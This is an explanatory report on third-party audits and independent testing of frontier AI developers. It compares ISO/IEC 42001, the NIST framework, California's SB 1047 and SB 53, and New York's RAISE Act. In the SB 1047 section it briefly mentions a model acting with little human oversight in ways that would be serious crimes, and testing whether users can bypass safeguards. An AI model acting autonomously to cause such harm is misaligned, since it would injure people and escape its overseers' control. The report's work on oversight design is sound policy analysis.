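# Third-party assessment of AI safety practices: standards-based audits and mandated independent testing

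## What third-party assessment is and how the legal designs differ

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is any check of an AI developer or its models by an independent organisation. The organisation may read the developer's records and interview its staff, or run experiments on a model. In the past few years, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels have written or proposed rules on such checks for the companies that build the most capable models. Some of these rules would require a developer to hire an outside auditor every year, while others require it only to tell the public whether it used one.

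The case for outside checks starts with the developer, which holds most of the evidence about its models and has a stake in the verdict. In an older example, American Airlines began using a computer program to book flights in the 1960s and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, recounts that an audit then found the program put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president did not deny this to congressional investigators, and called the preferential display, and the market share it brought, the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system.

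Outsiders can sometimes suspect a problem from a system's outputs alone. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it. But the same committee analysis describes most AI systems as "black boxes" whose workings companies keep as trade secrets. Judging a system by its outputs also gets harder as the number of variables grows. Anyone can check a calculator's addition, but it is close to impossible to work out how an admissions algorithm weighs essays against grades from its decisions alone.

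The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than purely internal review. But a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

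### Audits, tests, certificates and accreditation

Other industries have long relied on outside checks and have settled names for them. Many of these names come from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for such checks, which the Slovenian standards institute issued as a national standard (SIST, 2020).

An audit checks what an organisation does against a requirement set beforehand, called the audit's criterion. A familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. An auditor of an AI developer examines its practices, records and controls, such as risk assessments or the log of who can access the model's files, and reports whether they meet the criterion. The criterion may be a law, a published standard or a promise the developer made. An audit is standards-based if its criterion is a published standard or a framework that the developer wrote with reference to such standards.

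Testing determines a characteristic of something by a set procedure. *Conformity assessment*, an introduction from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives blood tests as an example. The laboratory takes the measurement, and a doctor may then interpret it. In independent testing of an AI model, outside evaluators run experiments on the model itself, for instance to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or how easily a user can bypass its safeguards.

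Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. For example, the organic label on a box of eggs means that a certifier has checked the farm against the organic rules. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation is an assessment of the organizations that carry out assessments. For example, an accreditation body confirms that a laboratory is competent to run blood tests, but does not evaluate any particular patient's blood.

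The same vocabulary sorts checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product. The check is still first-party if the maker hires a consultant but controls the work, so a developer that pays contractors to attack its model under its direction has not obtained an outside assessment. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a hospital does when it tries out an AI model before buying it. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

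A government regulator is strictly a second party under these definitions, because it acts for consumers and the public. But people debating AI policy usually use "third party" more broadly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, counts a government body's approval of AI systems before release as a form of third-party assessment. This broader sense is more useful for comparing laws.

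ISO/IEC 17000 also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm can be independent of a developer in this sense, but its impartiality may still be at risk if it wants the developer to hire it again.

### How much confidence a conclusion offers

Two auditors can examine the same company and find nothing wrong, yet give the public different grounds for confidence. Accountants call this confidence "assurance" and recognise two levels of it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022) is the international standard for assurance work other than audits or reviews of historical financial information. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance,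 the practitioner does less work and accepts a greater risk, but the work must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

Reports word their conclusions differently for reasonable and limited assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives model wordings. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion that what management asserts "is reasonably stated". With limited assurance, the practitioner writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. Readers can easily read too much into the limited assurance wording, because a practitioner who has examined little evidence will notice few problems. Both levels leave some risk of a wrong conclusion.

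Assurance is also harder to give on some subjects than on others. A company's accounts come from double-entry bookkeeping, in which records can be checked against each other, and the auditor usually knows the business from earlier years. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint, which a single employee may have worked out on a spreadsheet. The auditor may have no second set of records to compare it with and no known trend that would reveal an odd figure. A developer's claims about the safety of its models are probably more like the carbon footprint.

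Accounting also distinguishes attestation engagements from direct engagements, and the distinction applies to AI. In what ISAE 3000 calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, often the company itself, does the measuring, and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. An assessor who reviews a developer's own report on a model's risks is doing attestation work, and an assessor who runs new experiments on the model is doing something like a direct engagement.

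### What the published standards judge

An audit needs a criterion, and three documents are the obvious candidates to serve as one or support one. All three cover how an organisation manages AI, not how dangerous a given model is.

The first is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop or use AI. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to its online edition. Version 1.0, released in January 2023, is still current, although NIST is revising it. A July 2024 supplement covers generative AI, which produces text or images. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibility for risk, works out where a system could do harm, analyses those harms and acts on what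 it finds. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary on a software-quality site, contrasts the framework with a prescriptive standard because it sets out a process rather than a fixed set of controls. An auditor who wanted to use the framework as a criterion would first have to turn it into requirements that a company can fail to meet.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, and applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. ISO (2023) published it with the International Electrotechnical Commission in December 2023, and this first edition remains current. SIST (2026) also lists a European adoption of the same text, dated May 2026. Under the standard, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and societies, and keep records of this work. Certifiers can then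 audit the organisation and issue a certificate.

However, the organisation decides much of the content itself. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It compares its controls (the measures it takes against risk) with a reference list in an annex, and may omit items on that list if it justifies this in writing. Designated managers then approve the remaining risk.

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model gives some real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the developer assessed that risk by its established process, judged it acceptable under its own criteria, recorded its reasons and obtained its managers' approval, it could release the model and keep its certificate. A more cautious developer might hold back an identical model and would have the same certificate. The standard is still useful because it obliges a company to produce records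 that an outsider can later read. But the certificate is evidence about the company's procedures and should not be read as a finding that the model is safe.

The third document, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. ISO (2025) published the first edition in July 2025. It adds AI-specific rules to an older standard for all bodies that certify management systems, covering conflicts of interest, auditor competence and audit length, among other things. According to ISO's catalogue (ISO, 2025), accreditation bodies can also use it to assess certifiers. ISO does not certify anyone itself. An accreditation body checks the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, and the certifier checks the developer against ISO/IEC 42001.

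### Two distinctions among the laws

US state laws on advanced AI define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These laws therefore apply to few companies and cover only extreme harms. Other legislation covers harms such as discrimination by a hiring algorithm.

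The laws and proposals differ in two ways. One is whether they require the developer to undergo assessment or only to disclose what it has done. Under a disclosure rule, the developer decides whether to be assessed, and any pressure to hire an assessor comes from customers, investors and the press.

The other distinction is between examining a developer's practices and examining its model. An audit of practices may find that a developer kept every promise in its framework, even if the promises were weak. Testing the model may reveal a dangerous ability even when the developer's paperwork is in order. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

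| | Examines the developer's practices | Examines the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must undergo assessment | California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024): annual audit. Illinois's SB 315: annual audit. Great American AI Act (federal draft): licensed auditors, twice a year | European Union: outside evaluators and official inspection for the riskiest models. US proposals of 2026, Anthropic's among them: independent testing |
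| Developer need only disclose, or may choose | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: which standards the developer follows | SB 53 and the RAISE Act: whether outside assessors took part. California's SB 813 and AB 1405: rules for auditors, with no duty to hire one |

Several of these fit their cell only roughly. The European rules also rely on standards for the developer's practices, and part of what they expect of outside evaluators is in a code that developers may decline to sign. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes that evaluators examine the models and review the company's written risk report. SB 813 is the hardest to place because it creates no duty of either kind, and the standards it provides for cover both a developer's internal protocols and the system in operation.

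Two laws in the same cell can still work very differently, and most of the differences fall under five questions. The examples below come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which summarised the Illinois bill and the main federal proposals in July 2026.

1. Who must submit to assessment? Illinois draws the line partly by revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would draw it by the computing power behind a model.
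2. Against what criterion? The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following a framework that the developer wrote itself. The federal draft would also have the auditor judge whether the framework is adequate.
3. With what access? Illinois grants auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Anthropic's proposal is more specific and includes an unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models.
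4. Who chooses and pays the assessor? In Illinois the developer retains its own auditor. Anthropic suggests that government money or a pooled fund could keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.
5. What follows from a bad result? In Illinois the attorney general can obtain the report, and the public gets a summary. Under the federal draft a government centre could refer the matter for enforcement, and Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block a model's release.

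## California's SB 1047: a required annual audit, vetoed in 2024

In 2024 California came close to requiring the developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. It passed the Senate in May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to the bill-tracking page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (FastDemocracy, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. The audit requirement takes up little more than a page of the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

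### What the auditor had to do

The duty fell on any developer of a "covered model", regardless of the developer's revenue. Until 2027 this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

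No model on the market in mid-2024 was likely to qualify. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the required computing power.

From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to "annually retain a third-party auditor" to check its compliance "with the requirements of this section", which contained nearly all of the developer's safety duties. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. After that,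 it had to review its procedures every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The section prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

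SB 1047's ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk would have made its audit more demanding than certification under ISO/IEC 42001. A developer can keep that certification after releasing a risky model if it followed its own process. An SB 1047 auditor would also have had to check whether the release violated the ban, even if the company's process allowed it.

However, the clause did not require the auditor to run experiments on the model. The developer would have done the testing, and the auditor could have worked from its records, which accountants would call attestation work. The clause also did not specify whether the auditor had to provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could have met its terms with very different amounts of work.

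The developer had to give the auditor unredacted materials "as necessary" for the job. The auditor then wrote a report with four parts:

1. a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
2. any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had named senior staff to be responsible for compliance and given them real power;
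4. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The bill required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send the same copy to the attorney general. The developer could redact only what it reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full report, but the public could not obtain it through a records request. The developer had to keep the full report while the model was available and for five years afterwards.

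The bill did not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. A finding of noncompliance mattered mainly because the attorney general could read it and sue. Civil penalties against a developer applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Without harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could still ask a court for an order, so a developer that only skipped its audit would probably have faced an injunction but no fine.

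### How the audit depended on the rest of the bill

SB 1047 would have required a developer's safety and security protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The drafters seem to have intended this to make audits possible, since an auditor cannot check compliance with a vague promise. A protocol could have met this condition by naming the tests, the staff who run them and the results that would stop a release, but not by promising only to "test models thoroughly".

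The protocol also had to describe the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, which meant halting the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. The bill did not list those conditions. The auditor could confirm that the developer had written them down and built the means to act on them.

Besides the audit, a senior officer of the company would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general. The officer would also have had to explain how they had verified compliance and name any outsiders who had helped. The attorney general could then have compared the company's account of the year with the auditor's.

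The audit clause required only that audits be "consistent with best practices for auditors". It set no rules on who could serve as an auditor, how much the developer could pay them, or what other business the two could do together. The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules to ensure, among other things, the "integrity" and "independence" of audits, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve those rules. The board was to include people from the AI industry and the open-source community, as well as experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. No member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

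The bill required audits from 1 January 2026 but gave the agency until 1 January 2027 to issue its rules. Developers could therefore have gone through the first round with auditors of their own choosing and no binding rules on independence. The audit clause also mistakenly required auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of another section, which dealt with computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which contained the audit rules. A court would probably have read the clause as referring to subdivision (e).

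### What the bill prescribed and what it left to the developer

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could not have complied by writing a weak protocol and following it, because the protocol had to specify protections that would meet this duty. Binding rules for auditors would have added further state control.

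The bill was much looser about methods. The developer chose its own tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and could amend the protocol through a procedure it also wrote. It had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and similar bodies, but did not have to follow them.

The hard part for an auditor would have been reasonable care. It is a concept from negligence law, and courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt. The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met it:

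- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

The second of these is ordinary audit work. The third would have required knowledge of competitors, and an auditor could normally have read their protocols only in redacted form. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so an auditor could have assessed them all without reaching a definite answer.

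### How the audit duty changed in the legislature

The outside audit was optional at first. It became compulsory in June 2024 and took a different form by August.

| | Bill in print, 5 June | Privacy committee's version, 18 June | Enrolled text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Required from 1 January 2028 | Required every year from 1 January 2026 |
| Who could audit | Anyone; state accreditation optional | Auditors with state accreditation | Anyone who followed best practices and, later, the state's rules |
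| Effect on release | None | No use or release without an auditor's certificate | None |

The June changes came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also deleted a "limited duty exemption" that would have let developers themselves certify, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. Under the committee's version, a new Frontier Model Division within the state government would accredit auditors for three years at a time. A developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using a model or making it available. Wiener accepted the amendments at the 18 June hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

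At the same hearing, Wiener stressed that the bill did not require developers to get a government licence. That was correct, but the certificate was fairly close to one, because a state-accredited private auditor could have delayed a release by declining to sign it.

Legislators dropped the certificate over the summer. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked them to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to set standards, and that officials might be wrong about which measures work. Tech Policy Press recorded that the bill moved to the Assembly floor on 15 August with amendments that removed the division and narrowed enforcement before any harm. The version of 22 August, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*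 (2024) compares with the enrolled version, already required an annual audit from 2026. The division would have accredited auditors, so its removal may explain this change.

The final version therefore started audits two years earlier but made them weaker. A developer could release a model in February and hire its auditor in the autumn, so the public might use the model for most of a year before anyone outside the company reported a serious failing.

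### Arguments for and against the audit

Public debate over SB 1047 was mostly about liability, the computing threshold and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Few participants said much about audits, but several of their arguments are still relevant to the audit requirement.

Supporters argued that voluntary promises from AI companies were not enough. The privacy committee's analysis opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". At the hearing, Wiener pointed out that large developers had just promised in Seoul to evaluate their models for safety. Even if they all meant it, he said, nobody knew who would be running the companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor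 of the bill, added that companies that keep voluntary commitments fall behind their competitors. The well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

These are good reasons to have someone other than the developer check, but they do not establish whether an annual compliance audit is the right check.

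The hearing's one useful cost estimate came from Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill. He said that safety testing took a matter of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. That estimate covered only the tests, and an audit of the whole safety section would have cost extra.

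Opponents said the requirements were too vague to comply with. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called them "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that they were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations on which the bill relied were "significantly underdeveloped".

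Lofgren and Eshoo's point applies to part of an auditor's job, although they did not mention audits. Judging whether a company's tests were good enough to count as reasonable care requires some agreement on what makes a good test, and there was little in 2024. Even without settled science, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it had promised to run.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei commented most directly on the audit clause, in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. By then, Anthropic (2024) believed, without being certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". One of its remaining concerns was that the state could now issue binding requirements for private auditors, who would measure developers against every duty in the bill, including reasonable care. Amodei's best reading was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but he found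 the language ambiguous. He wrote that the result could be "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if the state handled the requirements well, but that audits might otherwise miss the bill's core safety aspects.

Amodei's concern was reasonable, because developers can't easily reject optional state guidance once an auditor uses it as the measure of reasonable care. But the same letter listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field. Anthropic was uneasy about the criterion auditors would use and the state's control over it, but did not object to outside auditors as such.

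### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to how the bill determined which models to cover. He wrote that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

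Newsom did not mention audits or auditors in his veto message. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might need to act without Congress, so long as its rules rested on evidence about what AI systems can do. Citing the veto as a rejection of mandatory audits would therefore be a mistake.

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California later enacted, again selects developers by computing power, the kind of threshold that Newsom had criticised, but it requires disclosure instead of an audit. Illinois later became the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), those audits begin in 2028, the same year that the privacy committee had once chosen for California.

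## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: disclosure in place of a required audit

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish an account of how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses outside assessors, and then to do what the account describes. It does not require any developer to hire an auditor or let outsiders test a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies most of these provisions. Earlier versions of both bills required an annual audit, but the final laws do not.

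### What a developer must disclose

The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with outside assessors in two passages. The first requires a large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, one of which is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The second requires the developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can include this information in its system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less publish only basic facts,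 such as the model's release date and intended uses, and need not mention evaluators.

A developer can satisfy both passages without using outsiders. Suppose a company writes in its framework that its own staff assess catastrophic risk and that it does not currently use third parties, and its transparency report states that no third-party evaluators took part. If both statements are true, the company has probably met these two requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, just before the bill passed, similarly says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

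A developer that did use outside evaluators can be almost as brief in its disclosure. The act does not define "third party" or "third-party evaluator", and it does not require the developer to name the evaluators or say how long they had access to the model. A company might even count contractors who worked under its direction as third parties, although their work would be a first-party check in ISO's vocabulary. The sentence "external experts tested the model for biological risks before release" could describe a two-month independent study or two days of work by paid contractors.

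The clause on standards works the same way. The developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. It can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or explain that it found the standard of little use for catastrophic risk. But the act also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so any commitment it makes there to follow a standard is binding. A company that promises to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is legally required to keep it, while one that promises only to "draw on" NIST's voluntary guidance has committed to very little.

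### What gives the disclosures legal force

A large frontier developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

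If a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the company releases a model without that test, it has broken its framework. If its transparency report claims that the laboratory took part, it has also made a false statement. A competitor that never promised outside testing could release an untested model without violating anything, which gives company lawyers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

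A company can also withdraw a promise. It has 30 days to publish any material change to its framework, along with a justification. In principle, it could drop outside testing on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and announce the change at the end of the month. The transparency report would still be due on release, so an attentive reader could notice that no outside evaluators had taken part.

Most breaches would be harder to notice than that. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists and whether a transparency report came out on time, but not whether the developer's staff ran the tests they were supposed to. The developer can also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the redacted information for five years, but the act does not expressly give any official the right to read it, so the attorney general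 would have to use general investigative powers to obtain it.

The act relies partly on whistleblowers to fill this gap. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it. Outside assessors do not have this protection. A draft from July 2025 would have prohibited contracts that stop an assessment firm from reporting a violation to the attorney general, but the enacted law has no such clause. A confidentiality agreement may therefore stop an evaluator from reporting that a developer has misdescribed the evaluator's work.

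### The audit that California added and then dropped

After the 2024 veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025 and took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea.

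The report supported the "verify" half with examples from other industries. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Energy companies had run simulations that predicted lasting harm, and the report argued that independent assessment of this evidence could have helped policymakers act on it. The report added that AI developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for such risks. They come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and have no commercial ties to it. The report also predicted that verified disclosures would push companies to compete on safety and might reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

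SB 53 did not contain an audit when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee that summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, treated this as a gap between the bill and the report. A teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty, the committee argued. Wiener agreed to an amendment under which each large developer would hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would report on two matters:

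1. whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety and security protocol (the earlier name for the frontier AI framework);
2. where the protocol was too unclear for anyone to tell.

The second of these would have been a useful check, because a company can easily comply with a vague protocol, and the auditor would have had to point out the vagueness. The amendment would also have given auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and required them to use people with expertise in both corporate compliance and AI model safety.

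In other ways the audit was weaker than the one in SB 1047, which would have made developers publish a redacted copy of the report. Under the 2025 amendment, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a "high-level summary" within 30 days. The summaries would have been exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general's annual report would have included them only in anonymised and aggregated form, so the public would not have learned from the state which company had failed its audit. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000, which is probably small next to the fee for auditing a company of this size.

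The committee presented the audit as the Working Group's advice, but the audit matched that advice only loosely. Much of the passage that the committee quoted describes the benefits of evaluation by large numbers of people who have no contract with the developer. The annual auditor would have been a single firm that the developer chose and paid, and it would have examined the developer's conduct, not the model. The report also recommended third-party verification in more general terms, so the audit was a fair attempt to act on its advice, though the report did not propose this particular design.

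The committee also relied on New York's RAISE Act as a precedent, wrongly stating that the bill, which had just passed both houses, required independent audits. An early draft did, but the version that passed did not. The committee's footnote links to an earlier print of the bill, which may explain the error.

California's audit clause lasted less than two months. It no longer appeared in the 5 September version of the bill, and the committee's September analysis lists its removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, were among those that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and reduced what developers had to disclose about outside assessors.

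| | Draft with the July 2025 amendments | Enacted SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of third parties, in the framework | The extent to which the developer will use them, and how, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" using them |
| Third parties, in the report on each release | Results of their assessments; how much access they had before release, and for how long; whether they were independent; any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
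| Whether outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Developer must describe how far they could | No requirement |
| Annual audit | From 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing violation that creates a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $1 million per violation |

The cuts to the transparency report have probably mattered more so far than the loss of the audit. No auditor would have started work until 2030, but developers would have had to answer the detailed questions about access and independence for every covered release since January 2026.

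### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path, but its bill started much closer to SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March of that year. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an annual independent audit of compliance with this ban and the bill's other safety duties. The audit report had the same four parts as in SB 1047, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Audits would have begun when the law took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer.

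The New York State Senate's revised *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both houses passed in June, had no audit clause. The March bill had copied SB 1047's rule that a safety protocol must be specific enough for a third party to check, but the June text required only that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act. That requirement is hard to apply because third parties no longer had any duties under the act. However, the June text kept the ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk and the requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

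Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with legislators, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. These dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the June text with a near-copy of SB 53. It removed the ban on risky deployment and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

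New York's wording on outside assessors differs slightly from California's, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the use of third parties. A company that uses none could still say so in a sentence, because it has little detail to give, but a company that does use them would find it harder to comply with a single vague line.

A bigger difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can write rules. The amended law lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to make developers name their evaluators and describe the access those evaluators had, but probably not to require an audit, since the power covers reporting and publication. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable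 general power.

In May 2026, Gounardes introduced another bill to restore the audit. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework and where the framework needed more detail. It would also check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials were consistent with the verifier's findings. Readers of a published framework can't check either of these last two points.

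The bill also has stricter independence rules than California's 2025 amendment. The developer could not make the verifier's pay depend on the result, and neither company could hold a financial stake in the other. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the state office would qualify, and the office could temporarily bar their staff from taking jobs with frontier developers. The verifier would publish a summary of its report within 60 days.

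### The first year of disclosure

SB 53 requires three state bodies to start publishing annual reports by 1 January 2027. The reports will cover safety incidents, whistleblower reports and possible changes to the act's definitions, but none has to cover outside assessment. California therefore has no official record of how many developers use third-party evaluators or what those evaluators do, and anyone who wants to know has to compare the companies' own system cards.

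System cards are difficult to compare. In its July 2025 analysis, the privacy committee noted that they vary widely in detail, which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others. It also quoted two cards from that year. In one, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In the other, OpenAI wrote that some of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. These important admissions suggest that companies will publish unwelcome results, but both reported the developer's own judgement. SB 53 adds a line about evaluators to such documents, but developers need not say in it whether an evaluator examined the most important finding.

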